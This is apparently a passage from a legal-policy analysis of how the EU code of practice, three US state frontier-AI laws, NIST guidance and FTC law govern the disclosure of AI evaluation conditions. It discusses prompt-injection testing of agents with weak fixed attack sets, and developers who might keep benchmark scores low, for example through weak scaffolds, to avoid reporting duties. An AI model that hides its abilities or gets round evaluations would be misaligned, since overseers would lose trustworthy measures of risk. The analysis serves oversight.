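| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The public, with redactions | No |
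| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same | The public, with redactions | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The same | The same, in machine-readable form | The public, with redactions; an auditor from 2028 | No |

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Developers that have not signed must still comply with the Act, but can show their compliance in another way.

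The safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which are among the most capable and could cause harm on a large scale. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

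Before releasing such a model, the developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The report must include:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks;
- how the developer ran and scored the tests, which tasks they involved, and how it elicited the model's abilities;
- how the scores compare across model versions and test settings, and with human scores where these exist;
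- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

This covers much of what the voluntary reporting standards ask for, though the list does not mention cost, run dates or crashed trials.

The code also sets a minimum standard for elicitation. Developers must at least match what likely misusers could get the model to do, and their scaffolds and tools must at least match those that people are expected to use with it. A hacking test with a plain scaffold and a small token budget would not meet this standard if real attackers could easily do better. Samwald and colleagues also want testers to have enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores.

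The public gets much less information. The developer has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary gives high-level descriptions of the results and can leave out sensitive commercial information. The developer could therefore report that a model stayed below a danger threshold without giving the number of attempts or the token budget.

The AI Office receives the full report, with no redactions except those national security law requires. It normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, but it can let a developer acting in good faith deliver it up to 15 business days later. In the meantime, the developer must supply an interim report that justifies the release but need not contain the evaluation results.

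Outside testers may reveal more. The code generally requires independent evaluations before release, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. After release, the developer must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

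According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. They include requesting information, demanding access to a model and recalling it. Developers had already published some of the relevant details by 2025, when the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' reports with the code's terms on elicitation. In those reports, it found flexible token limits for hacking tests and pass@5 results for some weapons-related tests.

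### The shared template of the three state laws

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the other two laws. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

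A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

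Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage these risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can publish this information in a system card. The laws do not require developers to disclose the scaffold, the number of attempts, the tasks or the attack set. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

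Companies send assessments of the models they use internally to a state agency, by default every three months, and the assessments stay confidential. An earlier version of the California bill would have made them public, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knows a larger token budget would greatly improve its model's hacking could break this rule by publishing a low-budget result as the most the model can do. A developer who made an honest and reasonable mistake would not be liable.

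Only state attorneys general can enforce these laws, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains, so a misled customer can't sue under them. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for later violations.

### What New York and Illinois add

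New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment introduced the revenue threshold and lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

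The amended text, introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026), also lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services require further reporting that would help safety and transparency. The office could probably use this power to ask developers to report the conditions of their safety tests, without a new law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires machine-readable risk summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software could collect and compare these summaries, but the format doesn't help if they leave out the test conditions.

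From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted material and reports whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own framework. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the developer's framework commits it to testing models with a strong scaffold and several attempts, the auditor can check whether it did so. But the law does not require the auditor to rerun tests, and the auditor can check little if the framework is vague.

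The start date for the Illinois risk summaries is less clear. The Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives no later date for the summaries, but they describe assessments made under a framework that developers aren't required to have until 2028.

### Guidance from NIST and CAISI

The US standards agency NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, publish voluntary guidance for developers. In January 2026, CAISI released a draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), for public comment. Its earlier advice on agent hijacking, which includes adapting attacks to the model being tested, is also voluntary.

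The state laws give such guidance a small role. A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards", among other standards and best practices. A developer could comply by explaining that it follows only part of a NIST guide. If it promised to follow the whole guide and didn't, it would violate its own framework, which all three laws prohibit.

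### A coding score with undisclosed exclusions

Suppose a developer runs 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, solves 75% of them, and publishes that score without mentioning the 23 tasks it left out. The score could be up to 3.5 points higher than it would have been on all 500 tasks. OpenAI disclosed that it had excluded this many tasks, but would any of these laws or codes have required it to?

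Neither the EU code nor the state laws would cover an agent evaluation score that appears only in a launch announcement. The EU code's safety chapter covers evaluations of systemic risk. Its transparency chapter also applies to less advanced models, but leaves the documentation of evaluations to the safety chapter (AGORA, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*). The state laws require developers to disclose results only from assessments of catastrophic risk.

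If an EU signatory also uses the score to judge how dangerous a model is, it must describe the tasks to the AI Office, and a description that left out the 23 exclusions would be incomplete. OpenAI once used a score this way when it counted SWE-bench Verified towards its rating for autonomy. The AI Office can also request a more detailed account of the evaluations, which developers must keep for at least ten years after release. The public summary could still omit the exclusions.

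In the three states, the developer could summarise the result without giving the number of tasks. An Illinois auditor reading the unredacted records might notice the omission, but would have to report it only if it violated the law or the developer's framework.

### An injection rate on attacks the developer chose

Suppose a developer tests its agent with a fixed set of attacks collected from older models and reports that 1% of prompt injections succeed. The choice of attacks can affect the result far more than leaving out 23 coding tasks, as the two versions of the automated attacker Shade showed.

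If a developer relies on an agent's resistance to prompt injection to show that a systemic risk is acceptable, the EU code requires it to test its safeguards under adversarial pressure with state-of-the-art techniques. A set of old, fixed attacks would probably not be enough, though the code gives jailbreaking and retraining as examples and doesn't mention prompt injection.

The random samples would help the AI Office to see what kind of attacks the developer used. They would be less useful for finding successful ones. With a 1% success rate, the chance that five random samples include at least one success is

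1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

The AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. It can ask for more than five samples, and the developer must also provide any individual runs that are important for understanding the risk.

The state laws are unlikely to lead developers to disclose the attack set. An injection that makes an agent leak one customer's emails falls far below the laws' threshold for catastrophic risk. If a developer included injection in its assessment, for example because a hijacked agent could carry out a major cyberattack, it could publish the 1% figure without describing the attacks. The ban on misleading statements might apply if the developer knew that stronger attacks usually worked.

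### Could consumer-protection law apply?

General laws against deceptive advertising can cover claims that the AI laws don't. New York and Illinois explicitly made their new duties additional to those under other laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision.

The FTC applied this to an AI product's performance figure in 2025, when it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the detector only 53% accurate on general text.

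A case over the missing coding tasks would be weak if leaving them out changed the score by less than a point, and stronger if it turned a loss to a competitor into an advertised lead. A case over the injection rate would depend largely on the wording. "1% of the attacks in our test succeeded" is a narrower claim than "our agent blocks 99% of attacks", which customers could take as a promise about real attackers. A developer that made the broader claim while it had much worse results from adaptive attacks would find the claim harder to defend.

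Consumer-protection law doesn't require developers to publish their test conditions. An investigator asks for the records only after somebody suspects a problem. Many buyers of agents are companies, which some consumer laws don't protect. For example, the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices covers only consumers, although a separate law on misleading advertising protects businesses.

### Who falls outside these rules?

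A company that builds an agent on another developer's model usually has no duties under any of the four. The state laws apply to whoever trained the frontier model. Samwald and colleagues state that the safety chapter is for providers of models, "not AI systems", although those providers must consider how others may build on their models. For example, these rules would not require HubSpot to publish the security tests of its Breeze agents unless it had trained a frontier model itself.

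In all three states, a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less only has to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It doesn't have to report any evaluation results. A developer whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations has no duties under these laws, however widely people use its agents. New York also exempts academic research at accredited universities.

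The EU code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their Model Reports. A signatory of any size can also skip the public summary for a model that is about as safe as an earlier one or safer. To qualify, the new model must not score meaningfully higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks. This gives developers a reason to want low scores on those benchmarks, which a weak scaffold or a small budget could produce.
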